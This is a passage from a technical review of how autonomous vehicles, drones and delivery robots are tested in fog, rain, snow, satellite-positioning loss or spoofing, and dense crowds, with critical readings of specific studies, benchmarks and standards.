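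*LIBRE* used a much longer chamber, with fog along all 200 metres of the track, rain along half of it and visibility adjustable from 10 to 80 metres. For safety, the team drove at only 15 to 25 km/h, with a passenger as a second observer. The fog took about ten minutes to return to full density between runs, so even in a good chamber a team can do only a few slow runs an hour.

Chambers are also useful for checking simulations. *SynFog* (2024) filled a small chamber with mist, used two fans to spread it evenly and photographed it every second as it cleared, while a laser measured its density. *SynFog* then rebuilt the chamber in 3D software. As the density changed, the colours in the simulated images followed the same trend as in the photographs, but those in images made with the standard scattering equation, which the filter in *FogDrive* uses, did not. The equation gives a good idea of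 how contrast falls, but it is apparently too simple to reproduce what a particular camera records under artificial light.

### Rain rigs

Artificial rain is less reliable than artificial fog. The *LIBRE* team found that lidars registered the water in its chamber as vertical "rain pillars", which natural rain doesn't form. The amount of water is often wrong too. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements by the ROADVIEW project at CEREMA's chamber and at an outdoor rig belonging to CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany:

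| Rig | Setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 | 8.7 |
| | 25 | 17.4 |
| | 50 | 31.2 |
| CEREMA | 17 | 19 |
| | 50 | 39 |
| | 101 | 83 |
| | 175 | 139 |

A report that a car passed at "50 millimetres per hour" could mean 31 at one site and 39 at the other. Rainfall also varies within a rig, which a single average doesn't show. With the controls set to drizzle, Xia and colleagues measured rainfall at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The averages for the five lines they measured ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour. If the delivery robot's ODD allows up to 8, moving it a metre sideways could take it from rain within the limit to rain at nearly twice the limit.

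The rig's drops were also unrealistic. Xia and colleagues compared them with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain from Zhengzhou, China, and found too many small, slow drops, perhaps because the nozzles broke up the water. They scored each line on how closely its drops matched real rain, with higher scores for closer matches. The two lines they preferred scored only 0.43 and 0.46, and they calculated the rainfall on one of these by averaging the values for neighbouring lines, which smooths out peaks.

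These errors can distort the results of a sensor test. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, a lidar registered fewer points on a target as the rain increased, but the count rose somewhat at the highest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers attributed the rise to the different nozzles they had used for that setting. Without that explanation, an engineer might conclude that the heaviest rain improved the lidar's performance.

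Testers can solve this by measuring the rain in the sensor's field of view. Xia and colleagues propose giving three figures for each test path: the equivalent natural rainfall, the uncertainty of that figure and the realism of the drops. They increase the uncertainty if lidar readings of a dummy at 20 metres differ from those in real rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) likewise reports drop sizes, wind and visibility measured under sprinklers on CARISSMA's outdoor track. Taking these measurements is more work than reading a dial, but other laboratories can't repeat the test without them.

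### Recording real weather

Recorded datasets contain real weather, including effects that simulator designers did not anticipate. For Boreas, researchers at the University of Toronto drove the same route repeatedly for a year with a camera, lidar and radar, so engineers can compare the same street in sun, rain and snow. An older dataset, Seeing Through Fog, covers about 10,000 kilometres of driving. ACDC pairs about 4,000 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with images of the same places in clear conditions.

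Even in these pairs, the traffic and the light differ, and nobody can choose the density of the fog. Wang and colleagues drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing between December 2023 and January 2024 and obtained 2,206 labelled frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow and 1,604 in fog. The sequences last about 20 seconds each, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames of fog may come from just a few streets on one or two days.

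### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used a range of models that label every pixel in an image as road, person, car and so on, all trained on clear street scenes. They scored each model on ACDC's real-weather images and on clear images with synthetic corruptions added, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the synthetic scores predict the real-weather scores perfectly, and 0 that they don't predict them at all.

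| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude that synthetic damage is a reliable proxy on average, though not for every condition. That seems too generous, because a better model tends to score higher on everything, so some correlation would appear even if the synthetic snow looked nothing like real snow. Comparing how much each model's score falls from its own clear-weather level would be a stricter test. The average also includes kinds of damage that have little to do with weather, such as image compression.

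The figure for fog is probably low because this filter lays a cloudy pattern over the image without regard to distance. Frost's effect on the models was closer to that of real fog. A filter that uses distance, like the one in *FogDrive*, might do better, but Panwar and colleagues tested that filter only on synthetic images and say users should check any result against real fog.

Wang and colleagues found larger discrepancies between simulated and real fog. They trained a camera-based detector called SMOKE on clear images and scored how well it found cars, from 0 to 100. It scored 7.9 in real fog but between 22.7 and 30.6 with three kinds of simulated fog, so the simulations greatly understated the harm from fog. With a fourth simulation method, it scored 38.8 in every condition, presumably because that method changes only lidar data and leaves the images clear.

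For lidar, the error went the other way. Another detector scored 58.2 in real moderate snow but between 18.6 and 33.2 in the simulated versions. However, the real and simulated tests used different streets and traffic. The same detector scored only 54.1 in light snow. More snow is unlikely to have helped it, so the difference may come from the scenes. If so, the choice of scene could also account for part of the gap in fog. A fair comparison needs the same street and objects in clear air and in real fog, which a fog chamber makes possible.

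Several newer studies check only whether synthetic weather looks like real weather. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports strong agreement between generated and real lidar data on four statistical measures. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until certain image features fall within the range found in real photographs. The paper states that this match doesn't establish whether models would rank the same in natural weather. A detector can make different mistakes on two sets of images even when their average contrast is the same.

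Synthetic weather has a better record in training than in testing. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports improved detection in real rain and snow after training on a mixture of simulated and real data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) argues for a similar mixture in snow, in which simulated scans add variety and real ones show how a sensor responds. Training data can be useful without being exact, because a detector trained on many kinds of degraded data relies less on any single cue. Test data needs to be more accurate, because someone will use the results to decide whether a robot may drive in fog.

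On this evidence, synthetic weather is good enough to reject a weak detector early or to compare two similar versions of the same software. Engineers still need measurements in real fog or in a well-characterised chamber to set the visibility at which a robot should stop driving.

### Can multimodal models tell what they can't see?

Some developers now want to use large models that process both images and text to interpret road scenes. Such a model should be able to detect when its view is poor. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,300 moments from K-Radar, a set of real drives in conditions such as rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models received a camera image along with lidar and radar data drawn as overhead views.

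Some questions ask whether a particular object is fully, partly or not at all observable with a given sensor, or which sensor has the best view of it. Others test spatial understanding, for example by asking a model to match an object in the camera image with its position on the overhead picture. A last group concerns decisions: where the danger is, what cautious action to take, and whether a proposed path is safe. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

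| Model | Observability | Spatial understanding | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 21.8 | 46.6 | 99.5 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| ObsDrive, trained by the team | 65.3 | 83.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the need for caution but can't identify the danger. The results may not support even the first claim. Qwen3VL-8B nearly always chose the right cautious action, but it answered only 13.5 per cent of the questions about single sensors correctly, when guessing among three levels would give about 33 per cent. A model that simply prefers the most cautious-sounding option could also choose the right action that often. A car controlled by such a model might brake in every rain shower.

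The effect of the weather itself is less clear than Yan and colleagues suggest. They report that most models judge observability best in normal conditions. But GPT-5 scored 39.6 per cent in normal weather, 48.2 in snow and 53.6 in sleet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. Two other models have identical results in all five weather categories, which is almost certainly a copying error.

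The answers are also somewhat circular, because some of the tested models helped produce them. Two drafted the labels and questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 15 existing models on observability, refined them. Human annotators checked every question against the sensor data and corrected errors, which limits the problem, but they reviewed proposed answers rather than judging each scene from scratch.

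ObsDrive is a version of Qwen2.5VL-7B trained first on normal weather and then on bad weather. This training raised its observability score by more than 20 points. Its path-safety score rose from 52.2 to 98.1 after training on normal weather alone, so it may have learned how the benchmark constructs its unsafe paths. On DriveBench, a separate set of questions with artificial weather, ObsDrive beat the original model in every category, but usually by only one or two points.

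These results are answers to questions about recorded scenes, and Yan and colleagues don't claim that they measure driving. The results still suggest that developers shouldn't rely on such a model as the robot's only way to estimate visibility. Lidar echo counts and image contrast are simpler signals, and engineers can check them against a visibility meter.

### Winter on public roads

Robotaxi companies also test their vehicles in cold places. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles driven in snow, in places such as upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Waymo distinguishes light dustings, whiteouts, slush, tyre tracks and patches of ice, much as an ODD taxonomy would. It says it practises handling loss of grip on closed courses and simulates rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.

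Waymo also claims that heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep its sensors clear, and that its software can tell snow, slush and ice from normal road and adjust speed and braking. These are the right things to work on, particularly keeping the sensors clear, since the software depends on what they detect. But the company gives no figures for how often a sensor iced over, a safety driver stepped in or a car slid. Even 90,000 miles in snow would be less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million driverless miles that Waymo claims overall.

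Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox chose Denver for its winter tests, as Waymo had before opening its service there. According to CBS News' *Autonomous vehicle company Zoox training technology in Denver*, Zoox said it would run a small fleet for a few months to train its technology on heavy rain and snow. Safety operators drive the vehicles manually and carry no passengers. The fleet can record how snow builds up on the sensors and what the perception software misses, but it can't show how the automated driver would handle a skid, because a person is steering.

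*Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (WJR, 2026) reports that Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras alone, and Waymo, which adds lidar and radar, are both bringing robotaxis to Detroit, which may allow a comparison of their sensors. US regulators have been investigating crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust. A season of service in one city won't settle which set of sensors is better if one company parks its cars in a storm and the other keeps driving. A fair comparison would require both companies to publish their miles, interventions and crashes for each kind of weather, along with the hours when they suspended service. Success in snow also wouldn't show that a car can handle other hazards, such as flooded roads.

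## Loss of satellite positioning

Satellite positioning can fail in fine weather with every sensor intact, for example when a robot enters a tunnel. The robot then has to work out its position from its own movements, a method called *dead reckoning*, and the error grows until something corrects it. The robot can also keep receiving satellite positions that are wrong, which is harder to detect and test.

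### How the position sources fit together

Most robots combine their position sources in a Kalman filter, a program that keeps a running estimate of the position and of its uncertainty. The filter first uses the inertial unit and the wheels to predict how far the robot has moved. When a satellite fix arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the fix:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (fix − prediction), with *K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

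*P* is the squared uncertainty of the prediction, and *R* is the squared uncertainty of the fix. If the prediction is uncertain by 2 metres and the fix by 1 metre, *K* is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the fix.

A full filter does this for many quantities at once. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, describe one that tracks 15 errors: three each for orientation, velocity, position, gyroscope bias and accelerometer bias. While fixes arrive, the filter can estimate a constant sensor error and subtract it. When they stop, any remaining error accumulates, and the other sources have to limit it:

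| Source | What it contributes without fixes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit | Rapid measurements of turning and acceleration | Position error grows with the square of time |
| Wheel odometry | Distance travelled, with no drift at a standstill | Slipping or worn wheels |
| Visual or lidar odometry | Movement relative to the surroundings | Bare ground, smooth tunnels, moving traffic |
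| Map matching | A limit on sideways error | Straight or parallel roads, inaccurate maps |

### How fast the error grows

An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of only half a metre after 10 seconds, but 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Even if the accelerometer has no bias, an error of just 0.06 degrees in the filter's estimate of the robot's tilt has the same effect, because the filter treats a small part of gravity as acceleration.

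Position estimates based on wheel rotation are much more accurate over a minute. The pavement delivery robot covers 90 metres in that time at full speed. A 1 per cent error in wheel size puts its estimated position 0.9 metres too far forward or back, and a constant heading error of one degree puts it 1.6 metres to one side.

A camera can also keep the error small for a short time. In *BEV-ODOM2* (2025), a system that estimates movement from a single camera had a median sideways error of 0.33 to 0.37 metres after 10 seconds on recordings from Oxford, compared with a limit of 1.83 metres for staying in the lane. But a vehicle at 48 km/h travels only 133 metres in 10 seconds, and many tunnels are longer.

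Cui and colleagues tested map matching in a spiral motorway tunnel in Hebei, China. Their program waits until the fixes have been missing for some time, then takes the recent dead-reckoned track and finds the rotation and shift that fit it best to the planned route. It applies the same correction to the current position, allows for the car's usual distance from the route line, and passes the result to the filter as an extra, rather uncertain fix. These are the deviations from the route, in metres:

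| Part of the tunnel | Largest, without matching | Largest, with matching | Mean, without matching | Mean, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long section | 386.3 | 22.7 | 142.9 | 0.7 |
| Curved section | 32.6 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Several covered stretches | 23.3 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The improvement in the long section is large, but the measure favours the method. It is the distance between the estimate and the route, and the program pulls the estimate towards that same route. An estimate 50 metres too far along the road would still count as on the route. Cui and colleagues say that the figures are relative to the route and plan to check them against an independent reference. Even with matching, the estimate was more than 20 metres from the route at some point in two of the three sections.

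They also include a check to reject roads running in the opposite direction. But the printed formula uses the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between track and road, which is the same for both directions. A test on a road with two parallel carriageways would show whether the program has the same flaw.

### Ingenuity's final flight

Mars has no navigation satellites, so NASA's Ingenuity helicopter relied on dead reckoning and a downward-facing camera. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025), a Kalman filter combined the camera results with inertial and altimeter data. Fierce Electronics' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* explains that the software predicted where ground features would appear in the next image and used the prediction error to correct its estimates.

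NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes the Ingenuity helicopter's 72nd and last flight, a short vertical hop over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples on 18 January 2024. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter landed with a high sideways speed and was on the ground by 32 seconds. The impact on a slope most likely made it pitch and roll so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped.

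A small error would have been enough to make Ingenuity's landing dangerous. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a speed error of *bt* after time *t*, so an error of 0.04 metres per second squared becomes about 0.5 metres per second in 12 seconds. That was roughly the highest sideways speed the landing gear could take, judging by a SpaceNews report that the helicopter had landed at 2.5 metres per second on Flight 71, five times its design value.

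That earlier landing was an emergency, also caused by trouble with visual navigation, which had begun on Flight 70. The engineers can't rule out that hidden damage from Flight 71 contributed to the broken blades. But they are fairly confident about the navigation failure, since NASA had designed the system for flat, pebbly ground. Tests over such ground would not have exposed the problem. For a drone on Earth, fresh snow or calm water could have the same effect, and testers can use the number of trackable features as the severity level.

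Ingenuity had survived an earlier camera problem on Flight 6, when a fault in the stream of images made it sway. It landed safely because its software stops using the camera just before touchdown. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* says that JPL designed the software this way because dust might obscure the images. This approach works only if the speed estimate is still good when the software stops using the camera.

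### Four ways to lose a satellite position

When the signal is lost completely, as in a tunnel, the receiver reports no fix and the software can switch to dead reckoning at once. The other three cases are harder to detect.

Among tall buildings, a satellite signal can reflect off a wall before it reaches the receiver. If the reflected path is 30 metres longer, the satellite seems 30 metres further away. Leblan, Rotondo and colleagues (2022), in *EN16803 European geolocation standard to certify mobility solutions*, connected a dozen identical receivers to one antenna on a vehicle. Beside a large building, all their tracks shifted towards it. Under trees, where leaves weaken and scatter the signals, each receiver gave a different track. Comparing two receivers of the same type might therefore reveal the problem under trees, but not beside the building, where both tracks would shift the same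 way.

Interference masks the satellite signals with noise. Positions scatter as the receiver loses the weaker signals, and with stronger interference it gets no fix. On an expressway, Leblan and colleagues found scattered tracks on the return journey, 20 minutes after an outward journey with no trouble, so a single drive could easily have missed the problem.

False signals can make a receiver report a position that looks normal but is wrong. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of a Norwegian interference trial, distinguishes two kinds of false signal by how they appear to the receiver. Incoherent signals appear to come from a different combination of satellites, so software has a fair chance of recognising them. Coherent signals look like a continuation of the genuine ones with a very slight shift.

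### Why a filter accepts a false position

Filters usually reject a fix that is too far from the prediction. This works for a sudden jump of 100 metres, but a slow drift can get through. Suppose a simple filter that estimates only position receives one fix per second, with *K* settled at 0.2, and rejects any fix more than 3 metres from its prediction. The fixes then start to drift by 0.1 metres per second. The estimate follows them, so no fix is more than half a metre from its prediction, and the filter rejects none of them. After a minute, the fixes are 6 metres off and the estimate is 5.6 metres off.

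A false satellite fix doesn't raise the stated uncertainty of the robot's position. After each fix, a standard Kalman filter calculates its new squared uncertainty as (1 − *K*) × *P*, where *P* is the squared uncertainty before the fix and the gain *K* depends on *P* and the assumed quality of the fix. The formula doesn't include the position the fix gives, so the filter reports the same uncertainty after a false fix as after a true one. An outage, by contrast, makes the uncertainty grow, which can trigger a backup.

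The best defence is to compare the satellite fixes with an independent measurement. *Two stage GNSS outlier detection for factor graph optimization based GNSS-RTK/INS/odometer fusion* (2025) checks satellite data against movement predicted from inertial and wheel data, without using the current satellite data. Slow drift is easier to detect over a longer comparison. A drift of 0.1 metres per second is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise over one second, but after a minute the delivery robot's satellite and wheel measurements differ by 6 metres, several times the wheel error worked out above.

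*Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos, University of Michigan, MODSIM 2026) describes a search for position errors that would make a simulated military convoy fail. The lead vehicle followed a set path, and a follower ran the autonomy software under test. The researchers injected three kinds of GPS fault into the follower's data: missing data, a constant offset and a growing drift. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising tests, set each fault's start time, duration and size.

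In the failures the search found, the follower fell too far behind, ran out of time, left the path or completed the mission badly. In the last round, offsets as small as 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second caused failures. Starting from 1.1 metres and growing at that rate, the error would reach the 1.83-metre lane limit from *BEV-ODOM2* in about seven seconds. Hickey and Vlahopoulos report that the search found many more failure conditions than random injection did.

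The 1.1-metre result also depends on the fault's timing and the software tested, so it is not a general safety limit. The tests altered the position data inside the software, which bypassed any checks in the receiver. Still, they show that engineers who test only complete outages and large jumps can miss other important errors.

### Switches, recordings and simulators

The simplest test is to withhold satellite fixes from the filter during a drive with good reception, while recording them separately to measure how far the estimate drifts. Engineers can repeat this from hundreds of starting points in one recording. The weakness is that the signal stops abruptly. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), which used a 20-second cut in simulation, acknowledges that real signals degrade gradually and intermittently. It also reports that tracking continued during the cut but does not give the position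 error at the end, which is the figure a user would need.

A signal simulator generates artificial satellite signals and can feed them to the receiver through a cable, so they don't interfere with other users. Engineers can create situations they could not arrange outdoors and adjust the signals as a simulated robot moves. According to Leblan and colleagues, however, the signals are idealised, and repeated runs on the same receiver always give the same measurements, without the random scatter found under trees.

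In record-and-replay testing, a test vehicle digitises the radio signals at its antenna, and a laboratory plays them back to any receiver as often as needed. This preserves real reflections and lets engineers compare receivers on identical signals. But the replayed signals don't change if the robot stops or turns, so the method can't test the robot's response.

Driving through real tunnels and city streets tests the whole robot, but testers need a way to know where it was without relying on satellites. For this, Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues used a very accurate inertial system with a ring laser gyroscope in *Odyssey* (2025). In car parks without satellite reception, it drifted by about 0.3 metres over an average of 450 metres (0.067 per cent). They drove 12 routes three times each and tested four programs that estimate movement from lidar. One of the programs also used inertial data,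 and another also used a map.

The programs had no particular trouble in the car parks, but they did in a short city tunnel. On one run there, all four failed as the car accelerated in stop-and-go traffic. The surrounding vehicles were moving together, and the programs treated them as the fixed background, an error that a test in an empty tunnel would not have revealed.

### EN 16803 for road receivers

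EN 16803 is the European standard for testing satellite positioning in road vehicles. Part 1 defines the terms and measures, and Part 2 defines the replay tests under normal conditions. Part 3 adds interference and false signals, according to SIST (2020), the Slovenian standards body. Part 4, approved in October 2024, explains how specialist laboratories should record the scenarios, including how to estimate the uncertainty of the reference track.

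The standard has six environments, such as rural and peri-urban. Each scenario combines one or more of them, and SIST (2025) counts 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible scenarios. The aim is for a receiver to get the same result in one laboratory's urban scenario as in another's.

Results are given as the errors that 50, 75 and 95 per cent of positions stay within. In an example from Leblan and colleagues, 95 per cent of positions were within about 1.5 metres in one replay and 3.5 metres in another. They recommend repeating a scenario until the average curve settles. Two of them work for a company that sells replay data, but the argument for repetition is sound. The figures date from 2022, and newer receivers may do better. Even in the better replay, the 95 per cent error was larger than the 1.1-metre offset in the convoy study.

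EN 16803 is less useful for testing a complete robot. *EN 16803-2:2020* (2020) limits its present release to terminals that use only satellite signals, so it doesn't cover systems that combine those signals with data from wheel sensors and cameras. A receiver that tests well may still feed a filter that handles outages badly. The series also isn't a certification scheme in itself.

### Jammertest

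Transmitting on satellite frequencies is illegal almost everywhere because it would disrupt other users. Norwegian authorities make an exception for one week a year for Jammertest, held on the island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland. The 2025 event had 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). The 2026 event is scheduled for 14 to 18 September, according to GPS World's *Jammertest 2026 seeks applications for GNSS resilience demonstrations*.

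The trial has four areas, including a road area for vehicles and a working airport where drones and helicopters fly landing approaches under interference. The organisers publish the test catalogue before the trial and a log of what actually happened after it, so participants can match each error to its cause. They can return the next year to check whether a repair works against the same interference.

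The organisers would like "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point, but the phrase would need a definition. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, the head of the event says the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point. The organisers don't collect information on participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their own findings, so companies can keep poor results private. A meaningful claim would include which tests a robot faced, its largest position error and how soon it detected the problem.

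### What to measure

The first measure is position error over time after the satellite signal is lost, with sideways and forward errors shown separately. The median error is not enough, because half the runs have larger errors. *BEV-ODOM2* adds *localization availability*, the share of runs in which the sideways error stays below a chosen limit.

Time to detection is the time from the first bad fix until the software starts treating fixes as unreliable. Testers should also record the position error at that moment. They should count false alarms on normal drives too, because a robot that treats every fix as unreliable would detect all the bad ones immediately.

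Testers can check a filter's uncertainty estimates by measuring how often the actual error falls within the estimated range. For a range of two standard deviations, this should be about 95 per cent of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. Kurda and colleagues compared scans from repeated drives and found that 96.35 per cent of the differences fell within the range estimated by their reference system. Testers need to calculate this percentage separately for long outages, because thousands of minutes of good estimates can hide a few minutes in which the filter underestimates its error.

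*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* describes a filter that can become overconfident without satellite positioning. The filter multiplies the assumed movement noise by (1 + 0.5*t*) after *t* seconds without a fix, which is a factor of 11 after 20 seconds. The developers tuned the 0.5 by hand to a simulated sensor, and they expect the formula to understate the uncertainty after long outages because real drift isn't linear.

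Recovery is the time the position estimate takes to become accurate again after the signal returns, along with the size of any sudden jump in the estimate. An overconfident filter that is 18 metres off but estimates its error at under 3 metres can also fail here, because it may reject the first correct fixes as errors. If it accepts them all at once, the planner may suddenly steer to correct an apparent 18-metre deviation. To avoid such jumps, Cui and colleagues reset the filter's uncertainty when the signal returns.

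### Hold, land, return or continue

The right response depends on what the robot can still measure and where it is:

| Response | Drone | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Needs a camera or another sensor to detect drift | Needs only brakes, but may block a road |
| Land or pull over | Needs clear ground below | Needs a clear path to the roadside |
| Return | Needs a reliable heading and position, and enough battery | Can retrace a short route with wheels and lidar |
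| Continue | Only while the possible error is smaller than the distance to obstacles | Possible while its sensors can follow the road or pavement |

Without satellite positioning, a ground robot can hold its position much more easily than a drone. A drone that only keeps itself level soon drifts at nearly the speed of the wind, so a light wind of 3 metres per second could carry it up to 30 metres in 10 seconds. Landing is therefore the better choice over an empty field, but over a busy street it may be safer to continue briefly on camera and inertial data. A drone indoors has even less room to drift, and one drifted into a wall on a film set.

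The delivery robot can continue on wheel data alone for only a short distance. If it is 0.6 metres wide and in the middle of a 1.2-metre pavement, it has 0.3 metres to spare on each side. A heading error of one degree uses that up in 17 metres, or about 11 seconds at full speed. With a camera or lidar that detects the kerb, the robot can go much further, because staying on the pavement doesn't require its position on Earth. If it loses satellite positioning halfway across a side road, it should finish crossing before it stops in a minimal risk condition.

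False positions make some of these responses dangerous. If the fixes drift east at 0.1 metres per second, a drone trying to hold its position will fly west at about the same speed to compensate. If it returns, it may land beside the pad. Once the software detects false fixes, it has to discard them and restart from an estimate made before they began, so it must have saved earlier estimates and sensor data. Engineers can test this by injecting a slow drift, letting the robot detect it and then ordering it to return.

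## Crowds

A crowd can leave a robot without enough information even when the weather is clear and every sensor works. Unlike rain or fog, people also react to the robot, so a test has to reproduce how they behave as well as how they look.

When the delivery robot is 1.5 metres behind a person half a metre wide, that person hides a strip two metres wide at a distance of six metres from the robot. When two people pass close to each other, the tracking software may swap their identities and briefly predict that each will walk in the other's direction. Localization can also suffer, because people may block all the landmarks that a robot uses to find itself on a map, as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out.

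The number of ways a crowd could move grows quickly with its size. If each person might go left, right or straight on, five people have 243 possible combinations of paths and ten have 59,049. Uncertainty about where people will be also reduces the space the robot can treat as free. If the software's estimate of a person's velocity could be wrong by 0.5 metres per second in any direction, it can only narrow her position three seconds later to a circle three metres across, which may be the full width of the pavement.

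### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what happens when a planner works with such predictions:

1. The robot tracks each person and predicts each path separately, for example by assuming a constant velocity.
2. It has no measurements of the future, so the uncertainty grows with every step ahead.
3. The planner rejects any path that crosses an area where a person might be. In a dense crowd, these areas block every way forward.
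4. The robot stops, or makes a long evasive manoeuvre that may be more dangerous than carrying on.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that more accurate predictions help in a sparse crowd, but that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone is going. For example, three people, each half a metre wide, might walk abreast towards the delivery robot on a pavement three metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, too narrow for the robot, which is 60 centimetres wide. A planner with perfect predictions of their present course would find no way through. But if the three people moved so that three of the gaps narrowed by 15 centimetres each, the fourth would grow to 82.5 centimetres, and the robot would fit.

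The mistake is in the first step, where the planner assumes that people will keep to their paths whatever the robot does. In reality, people in a crowd constantly make room for each other. Trautman's alternative, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with the probability of each path on its own, then multiplies the combined probability by a factor for every pair at every moment:

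factor = 1 − *α* exp(−*d* ÷ 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With *α* = 1, *h* = 0.5 and distances in metres, the factor is 0.98 at two metres and 0.39 at 25 centimetres. Five moments in a row at 25 centimetres reduce the probability to under 1 per cent of its original value. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, then recalculates. In the pavement example, the people could move over slightly in that combination while the robot keeps going.

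This only works if people move over. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) argues that the approach suits moving people, but that some situations need more complex social behaviour. A group chatting outside a shop may not notice the robot until it speaks.

### Trials in a university cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on lunchtime crowds at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel six metres through the middle of a cafeteria, among 5 to 30 people whose movements were unscripted. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and collected 488.

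A person walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The team counted these runs as unsafe. The noncooperative planner in the table predicted each person separately, and the two cooperative planners used interacting Gaussian processes:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at the same mix of densities |
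|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

After adjustment for crowd density, the best cooperative planner had half as many unsafe runs as the noncooperative planner. Trautman and colleagues conclude that cooperation made the robot up to 3.3 times as safe, but this overstates the effect because the noncooperative planner met dense crowds more often. It had 46 per cent of its runs in the four densest bands, compared with 19 per cent for the best cooperative planner. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's unsafe rate in each band to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds.

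The advantage disappeared in the densest crowds. In the top two density bands, all five of the best planner's runs were unsafe, as were 15 of the noncooperative planner's 16. Human remote drivers completed 85 runs without an emergency stop, so the abstract's claim that the best planner performed comparably with them at densities near one person per square metre may be true only of its speed. The density figures are hard to compare with those of other trials, because the team scaled them so that 1 meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd.

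The noncooperative planner often crept along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. A simpler reactive planner, which drove the robot in a straight line and could only slow it down or stop it, was always safe but made no progress at densities above 0.55. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, a camera and a laptop on a low base, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A planner that relies on people making room may therefore do worse on a low pavement robot than it did in the cafeteria.

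### How engineers simulate a crowd

Many simulated crowds use the social-force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. It treats people a little like particles that push each other away. In a common simplified form, each person's acceleration is

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) ÷ *τ* + Σ *A* exp(−*g* ÷ *B*) **n**

The first term returns the person to the desired speed and direction, more quickly if the time *τ* is short. The sum adds a push from every nearby person, wall or robot, where *g* is the gap between the person and that object, **n** is the direction away from the object, *A* is the strength of the push and *B* sets how quickly it fades with distance. With *A* = 2 metres per second squared and *B* = 0.3 metres, a robot 30 centimetres away accelerates a person away from it at 0.74 metres per second squared, while one 1.2 metres away has almost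 no effect.

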